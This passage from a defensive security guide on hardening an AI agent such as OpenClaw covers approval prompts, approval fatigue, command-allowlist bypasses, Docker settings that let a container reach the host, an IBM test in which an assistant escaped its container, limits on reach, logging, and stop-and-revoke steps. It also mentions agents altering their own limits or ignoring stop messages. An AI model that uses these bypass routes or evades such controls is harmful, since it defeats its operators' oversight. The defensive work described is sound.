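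Approval should instead cover one exact action. For issue 52, the prompt should show the amount, the full address and where the address came from. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends showing the effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. Showing the source is particularly helpful because few people would notice a wrong 42-character address, but most would hesitate if they saw that it came from somebody other than the reporter.

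The approval prompt should reach the operator through a separate channel with its own login, since a confirmation by chat doesn't stop someone who has stolen the chat account. An agent that can write to the chat might also post a misleading explanation next to a genuine prompt. For payments, the operator can see the details and authenticate the approval in one step by signing the command with a key on another device.

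An unanswered approval prompt should expire after perhaps ten minutes, and the gateway should treat expiry as a refusal. Otherwise the operator might approve an old request after circumstances have changed. Each approval should work only once and be tied to a hash of the action's details, so the agent can't get approval to pay one address and then pay another.

Refusing the last step doesn't undo the earlier ones. If the agent reads a tax return and then asks whether to email it, refusing stops the email. But the agent may still be able to disclose the contents in another way, and if the model is remote, its provider already has them.

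### Approval fatigue

People who see many approval prompts tend to stop reading them. CaMeL's developers list this as a limitation, and Willison adds that even security experts make mistakes when tired. Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing attack in 2025 while jet-lagged.

The gateway should ask for approval rarely, rather than rely on the operator to stay alert. It could automatically allow one payment of up to 20 dollars a month to the hosting company's known address, and ask about everything else that spends money, publishes code or sends out private files. An operator will probably read the prompts if there are two a month, but probably not if there are 30 a day, especially if the earlier ones were harmless.

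Software can also filter requests before they reach a person, but the filter can make mistakes. Shan and colleagues added such a system to OpenClaw. It checks commands against a list of safe operations and 35 detection rules, assesses their apparent purpose, and requires human approval for high-risk actions. Across six models, the highest share of attacks blocked rose from 83% to 92%, while the lowest rose only from 17% to 19%. The lowest share may have risen so little partly because a person can't refuse a dangerous request that the filter has classified as safe.

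### Why the command allowlist failed

An operator might hope to avoid most prompts by giving the agent a list of safe shell commands. OpenClaw had such an allowlist, and its developers fixed three ways around it between 22 and 24 February 2026. In each case, the allowlist and the shell interpreted the same text differently:

- The shell joined text across a line break and ran a command that the allowlist hadn't recognised.
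- Some programs contain many smaller programs. Approving one of these for a harmless purpose could also approve its other functions, including a complete shell.
- The list banned certain options by their full names, but the program also accepted abbreviations.

Suwansathit and colleagues trace all three to the assumption that a command's text is enough to determine what it will do. The IBM researchers found the same weakness in the GitHub assistant. Its developers had excluded obviously dangerous commands, but some of the permitted text and file utilities had lesser-known features for running other programs, which allowed full control of the assistant's container.

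Suwansathit and colleagues recommend an allowlist that interprets commands as the shell would. This should help, but is hard to do completely because permitted programs also have their own rules for interpreting what they are given. OpenClaw describes its current approvals as guardrails and recommends sandboxing and separate hosts for strong boundaries.

The example agent can avoid much of the problem because its collaborators are allowed only two kinds of request. To run the tests, the gateway can start one fixed program and pass it the commit hash, without using a shell or accepting a command from the model. The tests themselves still have to run in a container.

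### Containers and their settings

A container's protection depends on its settings. OpenClaw originally passed settings to Docker, the software that runs its containers, without checking whether they were safe. An attacker who could influence those settings could give a container access to the host's network, turn off some of the container's security restrictions, or share the socket that controls Docker with it. A program inside the container could then use that socket to start another container with more privileges and read the host's disk.

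Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that the isolation came from Docker's defaults, not from anything OpenClaw enforced. The fix rejects the control socket, several system directories and any parent directory that would expose them. However, the blocked list published with the analysis doesn't include ordinary home directories, so an operator who shares their home directory with the container could still expose files such as tax returns.

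In the IBM test, the researchers opened a connection from the assistant's container to an outside server, then found that the container could read cloud storage holding copies of other repositories. An agent's container should therefore have access only to the files the current task needs, and to the network only if the task requires it.

An OpenClaw operator first has to check whether a container is in use, because the project's documents disagree about the default. Eykholt and colleagues examined the code from February 2026 and found that the main session ran outside a sandbox by default, contrary to the draft OpenClaw threat model. Defaults can change between versions, and groups may have different settings from direct chats.

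The operator can test an installation by putting a harmless file with an unusual name in the home directory and asking the agent to run a command that lists that directory. If the file appears, either the command ran on the host or the container has access to the directory. The operator should repeat the test in each kind of session and after every upgrade.

### Limits on what the agent can reach

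Several other limits continue to work even if an attacker controls everything the agent does.

| Limit | What it prevents | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Separate operating-system account | Reading the operator's private files and browser sessions, if permissions are correct | Use any file or credential in the agent's account |
| List of permitted network destinations | Sending data to the attacker's server | Post data on a permitted site, such as GitHub |
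| Repository token that can only read and comment on issues | Changing code that other people run | Publish private data in a comment |
| Wallet with 50 dollars in it | Losing the other 450 dollars | Steal 50 dollars |

These limits work best together. For example, a separate account can stop the agent from reading a tax return that it could otherwise post on a permitted site.

OpenAI recommends placing a control as close as possible to the effect it limits. A spending cap in the agent's own software is useless against a thief who has copied the wallet's key. Keeping most of the money in another wallet still limits the loss, as does a contract account that enforces a daily limit the agent's key can't change. For code, the operator can let the agent propose changes but require a person to merge them.

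The agent must not be able to change its own limits. Eykholt and colleagues note that OpenClaw can typically access its own code and settings. A separate operating-system account should own the gateway's rules and the approval program, and the agent's account should not be able to modify them. This separation fails if the agent's account can run administrator commands without a password.

### Keeping a record

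After an attack, the operator needs to know what the agent read, what it did and who asked for it. OpenAI recommends recording the person who started a task, the agent, the relevant context and policy, each action and its destination, any approvals, and the result. For issue 52, the record should link the payment to the operator's request, the stranger's comment and the approval, because a list of commands alone would not show why money had left the wallet.

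Ordinary monitoring can easily miss such an attack. The IBM researchers tested their assistant in a cloud system that already monitored for suspicious behaviour, but the system raised no alarm because the commands came from a trusted internal service and not from an outside address. Security software on a home computer could also miss the attack, since the agent normally runs commands.

The gateway should send a copy of each record to another device, where the agent can't edit or delete it. The records should contain as little private text as possible, because private text would make them worth stealing. A record can hold a comment's identifier and hash instead of its text if the operator saves the original separately. The gateway should also log blocked attempts, because ten refused payments in an hour are a useful warning.

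### Stopping the agent and revoking its credentials

A stop control has to work without the model, because an agent that is ignoring its instructions may also ignore a message telling it to stop. The control should block new tool calls, end running commands and suspend scheduled jobs. Disconnecting the computer from the network is a crude but useful backup.

Stopping the agent doesn't invalidate a token that an attacker has already copied. Conversely, revoking the token doesn't stop a command that is deleting files on the operator's disk. OpenAI therefore treats these as separate operations and recommends planning for both. After a serious intrusion, the example agent's operator could proceed as follows, using a different device for steps 2 to 4:

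1. Stop the agent and disconnect its computer.
2. Revoke the repository token first, because other people run the code. Then check for changes and releases that nobody authorised, and warn users if necessary.
3. Move any remaining money to a wallet with a new key.
4. Replace the model provider's key, the chat bot's token, the webhook secret and the gateway's token. If the agent could reach the operator's browser, log out of every session and change the saved passwords.
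5. Use the records to find out what else the attacker read or changed, and rebuild the agent from a clean copy.
6. Find the limit that should have stopped the attack, fix it, and repeat the attack on a copy without real credentials before reconnecting the agent.

Credentials that expire quickly reduce the damage if the operator overlooks one when revoking access, but a thief may need only a few minutes. The operator can prepare by listing every credential and where to revoke it, on paper or on another device, and by practising once with a spare token. Otherwise they may spend the first half hour of a real attack looking for the right settings page.
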